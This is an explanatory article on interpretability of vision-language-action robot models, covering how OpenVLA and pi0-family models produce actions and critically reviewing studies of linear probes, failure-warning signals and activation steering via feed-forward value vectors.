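# Concept directions and activation steering in vision-language-action robot models

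## How a vision-language-action model produces movement, and where a direction could sit in it

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start from a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on demonstrations by real robots. The pretrained part, called the backbone, makes up most of the network and has two to four billion parameters in most of the models that *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists.

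Since 2025, several research groups have searched for concept directions inside vision-language-action models. A concept direction is a vector in the space of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) along which a nameable quantity varies, such as the arm's height or speed. Researchers shift the activations along this vector while the robot runs and check whether the arm moves higher or faster. This technique, called activation steering, leaves the network's weights unchanged. It is attractive largely because it requires no new demonstrations or retraining.

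Where one can push, and what the push does, depends on how the model turns its internal numbers into movement. Two designs dominate.

### Models that output action tokens

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, has the simpler design. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes one control step, which starts with a single camera picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision networks each turn the picture into 256 vectors, one for each patch (the count comes from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025)). The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network, the projector, converts the result into the format that a language model uses for words. Patches of the picture and words of the instruction are then all tokens, meaning positions in a sequence, and have vectors of the same length.

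The sequence then passes through the backbone, here the language model Llama 2, layer by layer. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for the word "eggplant" can pick up something from the patches that show one. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in:

x ← x + attention(x, other tokens)
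x ← x + feed-forward(x)

The vector x for one token after one layer is an activation. Each layer takes its input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the activation into one score for each vocabulary entry. In an ordinary language model, those entries are pieces of words. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least used entries with action tokens, which represent movements. An arm command has seven numbers, which describe a change in the gripper's pose. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin an action token. The model outputs seven action tokens one after another, software converts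 them back into numbers, and the arm moves. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, this happens about six times a second.

This scheme works poorly for robots that need fifty commands a second. Models for such robots predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future movements. With one token per number per moment, fifty commands of seven numbers already take 350 tokens. Neighbouring commands also hardly differ, so a model can do well in training by copying the previous token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed this on a toy curve-fitting problem and introduced a tokenizer that compresses the chunk first. The FAST tokenizer applies the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, which rewrites the curve of each number over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding then sets most of the wave coefficients to zero. A second step merges frequent combinations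 of coefficients into single vocabulary entries, much as language models merge frequent groups of letters. The model pi0-FAST outputs these entries.

An OpenVLA token stands for one value of one dimension of the movement at one moment, so it makes sense to ask which tokens raise the arm. A FAST token stands for a combination of wave coefficients, which may belong to several dimensions. Each coefficient affects the whole chunk, so no single FAST token is likely to mean "up".

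### Models with an action expert

The company Physical Intelligence took another route with pi0 (also written π0), which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe. It combines a three-billion-parameter backbone with an action expert, a separate network of about 300 million parameters that produces continuous numbers and has no vocabulary. The images and the instruction go through the backbone once. The robot's joint angles go to the action expert, together with fifty slots, one for each future command, which at the start hold nothing but random noise. (Black and colleagues call these slots "action tokens" as well, although no vocabulary entry is involved.)

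The action expert turns the noise into a movement by flow matching. In training, the developers take a real chunk A and a noise sample ε and mix them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, at τ = 1 it is the real movement, and in between it travels in a straight line with velocity A − ε. The expert learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the joint angles and the backbone's activations. (The paper prints the target as ε − A, which has the wrong sign for its own integration rule, presumably a slip.) At run time the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps:

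A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v(A^τ, observation)

On an RTX 4090, the image encoders take 14 ms, the backbone 32 ms, and the expert's ten steps 27 ms in total. Depending on its type, the robot then executes 16 commands (0.8 seconds of movement) or 25 commands (0.5 seconds) without the model receiving a new picture.

The backbone and the expert exchange information only through attention, layer by layer. The backbone's part is computed once per chunk and kept in memory while the expert runs its ten steps. A researcher therefore changes a backbone activation once per chunk, and the change affects the arm only if the expert's attention picks it up. An activation in the expert can be changed at each of the ten steps, so the researcher must decide whether to change it at all of them. In pi0, a vector added to the backbone after its last layer has no effect on the movement, because no attention follows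 to pass it to the expert. In OpenVLA, the same point is the most direct place to steer the movement.

The successor pi0.5 mixes the two designs. *π0.5* (2025) describes first training the backbone to output FAST tokens, then adding an action expert with random initial weights and training both together. At run time the backbone writes a subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert produces the chunk in ten steps from that subtask, without the original command. In pi0 the joint angles go to the expert, and the attention pattern keeps them out of the backbone, so activations there can reflect the arm's height only as far as the pictures show it. In pi0.5 the joint angles enter the backbone as text tokens, so a height direction there could simply be a trace of those numbers.

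Some models are hybrids. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA that several steering studies use, keeps the original backbone but replaces the output layer with a small network that computes continuous actions directly.

Before using such a model on a particular robot, people usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on demonstrations from that robot. OpenVLA's developers used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task and needed eight data-centre graphics cards for 5 to 15 hours. A lighter method that trains only 1.4% as many parameters needed one card and reached 68.2% success, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning. Success dropped to 47.0% when they froze the vision network, and to 30.3% when they trained only the last layer and the token embeddings. Useful fine-tuning therefore changes even the early layers, and a direction found in the general model may not point the same way in the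 fine-tuned one.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction comes from language models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on word vectors in 2013 and to later studies of transformers. The original linear representation hypothesis holds that a high-level concept, such as gender or language, occupies a particular direction, or a subspace of few dimensions, in the model's activation space. The difference between the vectors for "female" and "male" would be one such direction. If the hypothesis holds for a concept with direction v, one can measure and change the concept with little compute. Projecting an activation x onto a direction measures the concept with a single inner product, and replacing x with x + αv changes it, where α sets the strength.

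By 2016, researchers were training simple linear functions, called probes, to measure information in the hidden layers of neural networks. Activation steering followed in 2023, when Li, Turner, Zou and their respective colleagues changed the activations of language models during text generation, which altered the output without fine-tuning. Later work used the method to push text towards chosen attributes or away from harmful content, keeping the changes small so that the text stayed natural. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, using value vectors, the fixed output vectors of single feed-forward neurons.

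For robots, it helps to distinguish three claims about a direction. The first is that a quantity can be read from the activations, for example when a linear function of them predicts the gripper's height in episodes that were not used to fit it. The second is that changing the activations along that direction changes the command the model computes for the same picture and instruction. The third is that this change produces the intended behaviour in closed loop, where the robot executes the steered command, the scene changes, and the next picture goes back into the model.

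None of these guarantees the next. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined six robot models in more than 394,000 attempts at tasks. An early abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, from a stage when the study covered three models, reported that one can tell from the internal activations which prompt the model received with 99.3% accuracy. The behaviour nevertheless stayed the same with an empty prompt. Information can thus sit in the activations, in perfectly readable form, without steering the arm. (A scene that suggests only one sensible task could produce the same result, so it would be rash to conclude that these models never use language.)

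Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, using ideas from control theory. A feature is observable at a layer if one fixed function recovers its value from that layer's activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if one fixed change to the activations always yields a trajectory on which the feature lies in that range. They stress that the two properties are independent, and they report the degree to which each holds because neither holds exactly in practice. Their definition of controllability covers whole trajectories but does not require the robot to complete its task. For example, an arm that freezes will satisfy any height limit it started within. Steering experiments therefore have to report task success alongside the steered quantity, as theirs do.

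### What the tools of language-model research assume

Most of the methods in this field were made for text, and *Mechanist*-style catalogues list dozens of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, warns about moving these methods to robots. It argues that they rely on convenient properties that text models happen to have. It labels seven of these A1 to A7, including a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix, layers all of one kind, one forward pass per output and a target token that can be checked. It also sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, each of which lacks between two and six of these properties. This is dangerous because the tools still run and return plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean what they meant for text.

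OpenVLA's backbone has one residual stream, while pi0 has two, with 2,048 numbers per token in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert. A direction from one pi0 stream therefore has the wrong length for the other. A single stream can also contain tokens for image patches, words and joint angles, so a researcher must choose which tokens to use. Buurmeijer and colleagues average over all of them, assuming that the mean keeps most of what matters. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that Grant and colleagues found that averaging destroys information the model needs for acting, even though the averaged activations scored well on reconstruction, the usual check. The two positions are compatible, because a mean can be good enough for estimating one quantity and still be useless as a replacement for the activations themselves. But the good reconstruction score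 is an example of the plausible but misleading numbers described in the *Guide*.

A researcher can use the unembedding matrix to translate any internal vector into a list of words. *Mechanist* (2026), a catalogue of 32 analysis methods, notes that this translation is only as reliable as the alignment between the vector and the model's output space. OpenVLA's output space contains both words and movement bins. The action expert of pi0 has no vocabulary, and a linear map turns its final activations directly into velocities. The backbone of pi0.5 still has a vocabulary, so its vectors can be translated into words, but the model produces movement through a separate output.

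With flow matching, producing one output also takes ten passes through the expert. The expert's activations depend on the random noise as well as the scene, so the same picture and instruction give different activations on two runs. Researchers who compute a direction by comparing these activations have to average out the noise or fix it, and specify which of the ten steps the direction belongs to.

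The target of an intervention is also less clear in a robot. In a text model, one can check whether an intervention raised the score of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A robot at a table has many good next movements, and the bin a human demonstrator chose is only one of them. Jeong and colleagues point out that the rows of a language model's unembedding matrix supply natural directions for reading a concept, but a VLA has no equivalent for a future physical quantity. They then restate the hypothesis for robots, with directions that depend on the situation and the planned movement.

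### LIBERO, DROID and whole rollouts

Without a target token, the test has to be the robot's behavior, measured in rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene until the robot succeeds or reaches the time limit.

Tests on single predictions can be a badly misleading guide to how a model will perform on a robot. When OpenVLA's developers stored the model's weights at 8-bit precision to save memory, it predicted action tokens on recorded data about as accurately as the original, but its success rate on the physical robot fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, over 80 rollouts each. They attribute the drop to speed, since the 8-bit model ran at only 1.2 commands a second on their hardware and the controller expected five. The drop is a little under two standard errors, so chance can't quite be ruled out, but a faster 4-bit version scored 71.9%, which fits their explanation. A steered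 model can also do well on single predictions and fail on the robot, and for an additional reason. Each steered movement changes the next picture and therefore the next activations, so small errors add up, and after a few seconds the arm may be somewhere that the data used to find the direction never covered.

LIBERO, one of two test beds that recur in the steering literature, is a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks in four suites. Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long contains tasks with several steps. Simulation makes it easy to run thousands of rollouts from the same scene, with and without steering, and so to detect small effects. However, simulated tests don't include real friction, cameras or delays.

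DROID is a large collection of demonstrations that researchers recorded with real robot arms in many different places. The name also refers to the hardware, a Franka arm on a movable desk. OpenVLA's accuracy on the data stayed so low that its developers dropped DROID for the final third of training, but Pertsch and colleagues trained a FAST-based model on it that could follow written instructions in places it had no data from. Physical rollouts take time, and samples are small, with OpenVLA's developers running 30 rollouts per method on their DROID set-up. At a success rate near 50%, that leaves a standard error of about nine percentage points, so such a test would probably miss a steering method that made one task in ten fail.

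## What linear probes can read from the hidden layers

The most direct way to find out whether a quantity sits in a model's activations is to try to predict it from them. A linear probe does this with a linear function. The researcher runs the robot model without changing its weights, records the activation h of one layer at every time step, and notes the true value y of the quantity at the same moment, say the gripper's height. For a continuous quantity like height, the probe's prediction is

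ŷ = w · h + b

and training finds the weights w and the offset b that make the average of (y − ŷ)² as small as possible. For a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, the same sum goes through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a probability:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

The loss is then the binary cross-entropy,

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

which is near zero when the probe puts a high probability on the right answer and very large when it puts a high probability on the wrong one. The weight vector w has as many entries as the activation, so it is itself a direction in activation space. This is why people who want to steer robots take an interest in probes.

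Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large network trained on the activations could work out the height for itself from whatever visual information they contain, and its success would reveal little about the robot model. A linear probe can only weight and add the activation's entries. Even so, an OpenVLA activation has 4,096 entries, and a probe with that many adjustable weights can match a modest set of examples by coincidence, so it should be judged by its score on recordings that weren't used to fit it.

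Test recordings for a probe are easy to choose badly in robotics. Camera frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and so are their activations. If a researcher shuffles all frames and sets some aside for testing, nearly every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorizing. Researchers usually avoid this by splitting the data by episode, so that all frames from one attempt are in the same set. Even this may not be enough if two episodes start from the same arrangement and unfold in the same way, which happens often in a simulator with ten tasks.

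### Bowls, plates and grasps in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (February 2025), Lu, Li and colleagues tested whether plain facts about a scene can be read from OpenVLA. They used a version fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, in which each of the ten tasks is to pick up a black bowl from a described place and put it on the plate. They probed all 33 hidden states, which are the embeddings entering the backbone (layer 0) and the outputs of its 32 layers.

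Detector functions in the simulator supplied the labels. The object state has 224 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a bowl is on a plate, written on(bowl_1, plate_1), or whether a drawer is open. The action state has 12 statements about which object the gripper holds and which object it should move towards next. When the gripper has just lifted the bowl, grasped(bowl_1) and should-move-towards(plate_1) are true. Lu and colleagues ran OpenVLA until they had five successful episodes for each of the ten tasks, 50 in all, and split them by episode. At each layer they trained one probe for the object state and one for the action state, 66 probes in total, with a separate row of weights for each statement.

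Before training, they dropped every statement that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. This removed all statements about the stove, which stays off, and about objects being on the table. They say these statements never change, but in their own illustration on-table(bowl_1) turns false as the gripper lifts the bowl.

Probe accuracy on the test episodes was above 0.90 in most layers for both objects and actions, and was markedly lower only in layer 0. Lu and colleagues did not find the order they had expected, with object relations readable in early layers and grasps and subgoals in later ones, where the model has already combined the image with the instruction.

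An accuracy of 0.90 is hard to interpret here. A statement that is true in 3% of frames passes the filter, and a probe that always answers no is right about it 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not balance the classes or report this baseline, so some of their accuracies could be below it. They also average over all statements of one type, which mixes the one that decides success, on(bowl_1, plate_1), with many that rarely change. The poor result at layer 0 does suggest that later layers contain something more, though not how much more.

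The scenes are a bigger problem, as Lu and colleagues point out. Apart from the two black bowls, every object stands in the same place in all ten tasks, and the bowl always goes to the plate. A probe could get most of the labels right by recognising the task and roughly how far along it is, without any representation of "on" or "left of". The instruction alone identifies the task. Holding out whole tasks or layouts would expose this shortcut, but splitting by episode doesn't, because the test episodes come from the same ten tasks. The shortcut would also explain the missing order across layers, since every layer could encode the task and its progress. Lu and colleagues likewise suspect that the classification was too easy to show differences between layers, and they want more varied data before judging their hypotheses.

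They also connected the probes to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that plans and checks with explicit symbolic statements. A user picks a command in DIARC, which passes it to OpenVLA to move the simulated arm. At every step, one probe reads the layer that scored best for object states and another reads the layer that scored best for action states. DIARC turns each positive result into a statement such as grasped(bowl_1) and adds it to its stored beliefs. It can then check for contradictions, such as a bowl being on the plate and inside the drawer at once. A screen shows the camera image next to the statements, with newly true ones in green and newly false ones in red.

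For now DIARC only monitors, and Lu and colleagues leave intervention to future work. I would be cautious about the contradiction check, because the probe predicts each statement independently and a contradiction may just be a probe error. The probes were also trained only on successful episodes, with no examples of dropped bowls or slipped grasps, which are the moments when one would want a monitor.

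### What the picture will look like next

A model's activations might also carry information about what is going to happen. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for it with 400 episodes from the four LIBERO suites, 66,931 steps in all. They took the vectors that represent the picture's patches at the input of the backbone and averaged them into one vector e_t for each time step t. From the activations at time t, their probes had to predict how this vector would change over the next K steps:

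Δe = e_(t+K) − e_t

The probes predict the change from one picture to the next, because consecutive pictures are so alike that predicting the next picture itself would be trivial. They read layers 7, 15, 22 and 30.

The score in such a regression is R², the share of the variation that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On test data, the best probes reached an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for K = 1, depending on the suite, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for K = 30. Activations from the middle layers gave the best predictions. Small neural networks never did significantly better than the linear probes, and in 14 of 48 comparisons they did significantly worse at the 90% level. This fits with the information lying along directions, although 400 episodes may be too few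 to train the neural networks well.

Part of the rise from 1 step to 30 needs no knowledge of the future. The target contains −e_t, and the present picture is easy to read from the activations. If the pictures now and K steps later have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, a probe that knows only the present one already achieves

R² = (1 − ρ)/2

This is close to zero while the pictures are nearly identical and rises towards one half as they become less alike, so an R² of 0.52 after thirty steps is much less impressive than it looks.

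As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the embeddings e_t alone, and the probes with access to activations scored higher for every suite and every K. The comparison slightly favours the activation probes, since 12 of the 16 best probes received the embeddings as well as the activations. The permutation tests are weaker evidence than their p-value suggests. They shuffled the labels 100 times for each of 123 probes, and no shuffled version matched the real one, giving p < 0.0001 overall. But shuffling single steps destroys the similarity between neighbouring steps, so the real data would outscore the shuffled data fairly easily. They split the data chronologically and tested on the last 15%, which is as strict as splitting by episode only if the cuts fall between episodes.

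OpenVLA's layers probably contain information about the coming change that the current picture lacks. Molinari and colleagues call this an implicit world model, but a more modest explanation is equally consistent with the results. OpenVLA is trained to predict the arm's next movement from the picture and the instruction, and that movement is most of what changes in the picture. The advantage over the baseline was smaller in the versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, which people use to perform LIBERO tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that the robot relies on this information.

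### Position and movement in four models

Buurmeijer and colleagues probed physical quantities, which are closer to what one would want to steer. They call their probes observers because the probes serve a controller. The September 2026 version of their paper covers four VLAs, including models that output action tokens and models that use flow matching. The probes predict the robot's state (the gripper's position and orientation, and whether it is open) and its actions (the commanded changes in these). The team trained a regression probe for each continuous quantity and a yes-or-no probe for the gripper at every layer, and showed the best layer for each.

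Linear probes predict position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. At 0.81, the typical error is 0.44 standard deviations. If the gripper's height has a standard deviation of about 10 cm, that is an error of more than 4 cm, which is small enough to tell high from low but too large for placing a cup on a saucer.

Actions are harder to read, and their scores are about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. This may be due to the labels rather than the activations. The labels come from recorded demonstrations, and a demonstrator's movement at any given moment is partly arbitrary. Two people may approach the same mug at different speeds and from different sides. DROID contains demonstrations from many real places, so more of the variation in its labels is probably unpredictable from a picture and an instruction, whatever the probe or model.

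The paper's abstract on an ICML 2026 workshop page described OpenVLA's action features as "poorly linearly separable", unlike pi0.5's, and concluded that observability depends strongly on a model's design. The September version no longer contains this claim, and its abstract reports that linear observers recover state and action information in both kinds of architecture.

The earlier contrast between pi0.5 and OpenVLA is unreliable because Buurmeijer and colleagues tested pi0.5 on LIBERO and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by real robots. A difference in scores could therefore come from either the model or the dataset. The gap between DROID and LIBERO shows how much of that difference the dataset might explain. R² is also a poor measure for comparisons across datasets because it depends on how much a quantity varies in the data, so the same probe error in centimetres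 can give different scores.

OpenVLA's unembedding matrix is a linear map from the last hidden layer to token scores, and the highest-scoring token determines the movement. The model's command must therefore be linearly readable at the last layer from the token that produces it. A probe that does badly on OpenVLA's actions may be reading the wrong token or an average over hundreds of tokens, or it may be scored against a demonstrator's action that differs from the model's.

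Position scores are also hard to compare across models, because some models receive the robot's joint state as input, and the gripper's position can be calculated from the joint angles. A probe on pi0.5 with an R² near 1 may therefore only recover the input. Any position information in OpenVLA's layers has to come from the image, so a somewhat lower score there could be the more substantial result. To check whether the pi0.5 probe only recovers the input, one could fit the same probe to the joint angles alone, much as Molinari and colleagues did with their embeddings, or give pi0.5 false joint angles and see whether the probe's estimate matches them or the image.

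### Signs of failure

Probes can also help predict when a robot will fail at a task. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla recorded activations from the action expert of pi0.5 during LIBERO tasks and trained probes for movement direction and gripper state. They then used summaries of the probes' behaviour over an episode to predict which episodes would fail. The most useful predictor was the direction probe's confidence, which for this kind of probe normally means how far its probabilities are from an even guess. Summaries of the model's attention to the image also helped, while the gripper probes were weaker predictors.

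Like Molinari and colleagues, Yang and Mokalla used random labels as a control. Probes trained on random labels have the same capacity but nothing meaningful to learn, and the comparison showed that meaningful direction labels mattered for the signal. This makes it less likely that confidence only measures how unusual an activation is. Yang and Mokalla's abstract ranks the signals but gives no scores, so it is unclear how many failures such an alarm would catch. Summaries of a whole episode can also include the time after the mishap. Failed rollouts run until the time limit and successful ones stop early, so episode length alone could reveal the outcome unless the analysis controls for it.

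In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran a fine-tuned OpenVLA 20 times on each of five LIBERO-Long tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then tested how well a probe at layer 16 could identify the last 15 steps before each failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen step from just before a failure a higher score than a randomly chosen earlier step 97% of the time. A baseline that measured how much the model's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than chance.

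Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on episodes that started from identical simulator states, with the same random seed. If the robot goes wrong at the same point in both sets of episodes, the probe can succeed just by recognising that point. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe's score dropped to 0.689, and that test still reused the same starting states. They state that their results do not establish prediction on independent episodes.

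The alarm also went off often in undisturbed runs, averaging 3.32 times per episode with a threshold that 95% of steps in those runs stay below. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot fails 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes. But more than half of the attempts succeed, and an operator who gets about three alarms in each one will soon ignore the alarms.

### Why readable does not mean used

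Information can stay in the residual stream simply because no layer has cancelled it. For example, a probe may find the joint angles that enter pi0.5 whether or not any later layer uses them. Similarly, Grant and colleagues could tell prompts apart almost perfectly even though the robot's behaviour stayed the same.

A probe may also detect a variable that is correlated with the one it was trained to predict. In a pick-and-place task, the gripper's height, the phase of the task and whether the gripper holds something all change together. A probe for any one of them can score well by reading another, and the score does not show which of them the model relies on.

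Even when the model does use the quantity, the probe's weights can point the wrong way for steering. Suppose one entry of the activation equals height plus the brightness of the scene, and another equals brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1), and recovers height exactly. But when the arm actually rises, only the first entry changes, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Someone who adds w to the activation to raise the arm also lowers the second entry, and later layers will process that as a darker scene. In general, for two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a shared covariance Σ, the best linear probe is

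w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

while the activations of the two classes differ, on average, by μ₁ − μ₀. The two directions coincide when the other variation is equally strong in every direction, which real activations don't satisfy. Mahato and Ren tried both kinds of direction, and at layer 16 the difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.654 against 0.972 for the probe. (They computed the means over whole episodes and trained the probe on single steps, so the geometry accounts for only part of the gap.)

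To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, one has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. Mahato and Ren point to a method from language-model research that removes the information. The researcher fits a probe, deletes the part of every activation that lies along its weights,

h ← h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

and fits a new probe to what is left, repeating this until no linear probe beats guessing. If the model then behaves as before, it was not relying on anything those probes could read. Mahato and Ren did not run this test on OpenVLA and never alter its activations. Molinari and colleagues could not intervene through their probes, because they had averaged over the image patches and had no way to convert a predicted change back into changes for single tokens. Buurmeijer and colleagues do intervene, with a controller that pushes activations along the probe's own weights.

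## Directions labelled by the words they promote

Häon and colleagues steer a robot with the value vectors of the network's feed-forward layers, which the network itself adds to the residual stream. They find the words each vector makes more likely, pick out the vectors whose words mean "slow" or "up", and activate these while the robot runs. Labelling the vectors this way needs no robot data. Fitting a probe requires recordings with known values of the quantity being probed, and the probe's weights may still be the wrong vector to add.

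### From a neuron to a list of words

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the token's activation x and multiplies its own value vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_m(x) w_m

Training fixes the value vectors w_i, so only the coefficients f_i(x) depend on the picture and the instruction. OpenVLA has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, which makes 352,256 value vectors. (Häon and colleagues give one fewer, perhaps because they count from zero.) Each coefficient is a product of two factors:

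f_i(x) = GELU(a_i · x) · (b_i · x)

Here a_i and b_i are fixed vectors, and the function GELU turns negative inputs into roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron sometimes subtracts its value vector.

After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary entry t by the inner product of the final activation with a row u_t of the unembedding matrix. The final activation is a running sum that includes f_i(x) w_i, so neuron i directly contributes

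f_i(x) · (u_t · w_i)

to the score of t. In terms of probabilities, it multiplies the chance of t by exp(f_i(x) · (u_t · w_i)), before the model rescales all the chances to add up to one. The entries with the largest u_t · w_i are those that the neuron promotes most when its coefficient is positive, and sorting them gives a list of words for every value vector. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading for language models in 2022. It leaves out a normalization step before the unembedding, and it covers only the direct contribution, without anything that later layers do with the vector.

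These are some of the lists that Häon and colleagues print, shortened in places:

| Model | Top vocabulary entries of one value vector | Shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, layer 6 | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock, unsplash | websites for pictures |
| PaliGemma, layer 14 | mouse, keyboard, keys, KEY, clavier | computer input devices |
| pi0-FAST, layer 15 | tough, strength, toughness, strongest | strong |
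| pi0-FAST | slow, slowly, Slow, and four action tokens | slow |
| pi0-FAST | High, HIGH, yüksek, 高, hoog | high |
| OpenVLA | up, Up, Up, up, UP | up |

Physical Intelligence built pi0 and pi0-FAST from PaliGemma, a vision-language model. Words repeat in the lists because the vocabulary has separate entries for capitalized forms and for forms preceded by a space. The list for "high" includes the Turkish, Chinese and Dutch words for "high", so the vector reflects the word's meaning and not just its spelling.

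Häon and colleagues often call their second model "π0", but their lists of promoted tokens include action tokens, which π0 doesn't have. Their project page labels the robot runs as π0-FAST, which has no action expert, so these results are not evidence about models that have one.

### Choosing neurons and fixing their coefficients

With hundreds of thousands of lists, someone has to find the ones about speed or height. Häon and colleagues sometimes did it by hand, searching the lists for keywords. For the simulations they used an automatic procedure. It first turns each value vector into a point that represents its words, by averaging the unembedding rows of its five top entries, with more weight on those it promotes more strongly:

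e_i = Σ softmax(u_t · w_i) u_t, summed over the five top entries t

It then groups each point with its nearest neighbours, in groups of 10, 20 or 40, and averages the points in each group. To find the cluster for "up", it takes the group whose average is closest in direction to the unembedding row for the word "up".

To steer, one sets the coefficient of every neuron in the chosen set S to a constant α and leaves all others alone:

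f̃_i(x) = α if i is in S, and f_i(x) otherwise

The layer's output then changes by

Δx = Σ (α − f_i(x)) w_i, summed over the neurons in S

If a neuron's coefficient would have been 0.3 and α is 10, the intervention adds 9.7 times the neuron's value vector. This is close to adding a fixed vector, except that a neuron that already fires strongly changes less, and a coefficient above α decreases. The formula is the same for every token, so it applies to image patches as well as words.

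In exploratory runs with OpenVLA, Häon and colleagues also tried setting only the first factor of the product, so that the coefficient became GELU(α) · (b_i · x), and found that this performed similarly. That is a little surprising, because the input still determines the sign of the coefficient, and where it is negative, the intervention suppresses the word "up" instead of promoting it.

OpenVLA's commands consist of action tokens, so promoting the word "up" does not itself move the arm. A higher score for "up" changes the output only if it exceeds the best action token's score, and then the model outputs a word where the robot needs a command. If the cluster raises the arm, it must do so by causing later layers to promote different action tokens, which the word list cannot show. Some value vectors, like the "slow" vector in the table, promote action tokens as well as words, so they can affect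 commands directly. The second token on the list for one of OpenVLA's "up" vectors is an action token with the value 0.428.

Even that token is hard to interpret, because OpenVLA uses the same 256 action tokens for all seven numbers of a command, and a token's effect depends on its place in the sequence. A value of 0.428 means forward movement in the first place, upward movement in the third, and a gripper setting in the seventh. A neuron that promoted this token everywhere would push all seven numbers towards the same value. The link between tokens and movements is even looser in pi0-FAST, because each token stands for a combination of wave coefficients.

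The grouping can confuse opposites, because people use words like "fast" and "slow" in the same kinds of sentence and language models tend to give such words similar vectors. In the tables, the top five entries of one "up" vector end with "Down", and the entries of one vector that Häon and colleagues selected for "low" begin "low, high, low, high". Such a vector may represent height in general rather than high or low. Häon and colleagues also note that a cluster for "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and they found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

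### What the lists show about robot training

Häon and colleagues first used the lists to study what happens to a language model's concepts when it learns to control a robot. They sampled 10 value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of the robot model, and called a vector meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 entries followed a common pattern. They counted a pattern as non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as the words sharing their first three letters, and as semantic otherwise.

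The share of vectors with a pattern, and the share with a semantic one, were about the same in the two models. The samples can rule out only a large change, because each share is based on 180 vectors, ten from each of 18 layers. If the true share is near one half, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a change of less than ten points would probably go unnoticed. Within a single layer, one vector shifts the share by ten points. The threshold of four entries out of thirty is also lenient and leaves room for judgement about what counts as a pattern.

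Häon and colleagues conclude that robot training leaves the semantic concepts in place and that they remain available for control. If the shares really are equal, it is plausible that the concepts are still there, but it does not follow that they can be used for control. A value vector can keep its old word list simply because nothing in training changed it. For example, layer 18 of the robot model has a vector for given names ("javier, jorge, alberto" and so on). This has no obvious use in picking up bowls, and layer 18 is the last layer, so no later layer could respond to it. The vector is probably a leftover, and the word lists alone can't separate leftovers from concepts that the robot uses.

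Action tokens appear in the lists at every layer and make up the largest share in the last. A high share is expected there because the last layer's output goes almost directly to the unembedding matrix. Their presence in layer 1 is more interesting, but the reading is also less trustworthy there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, discusses the logit lens, which applies the same translation to whole activations. It warns that the unembedding matrix expects activations in the format of the final layer, which those of earlier layers may not have. It also notes that the technique is correlational, since it doesn't test what role the decoded words play in the model's computation. Both limitations apply to value vectors too.

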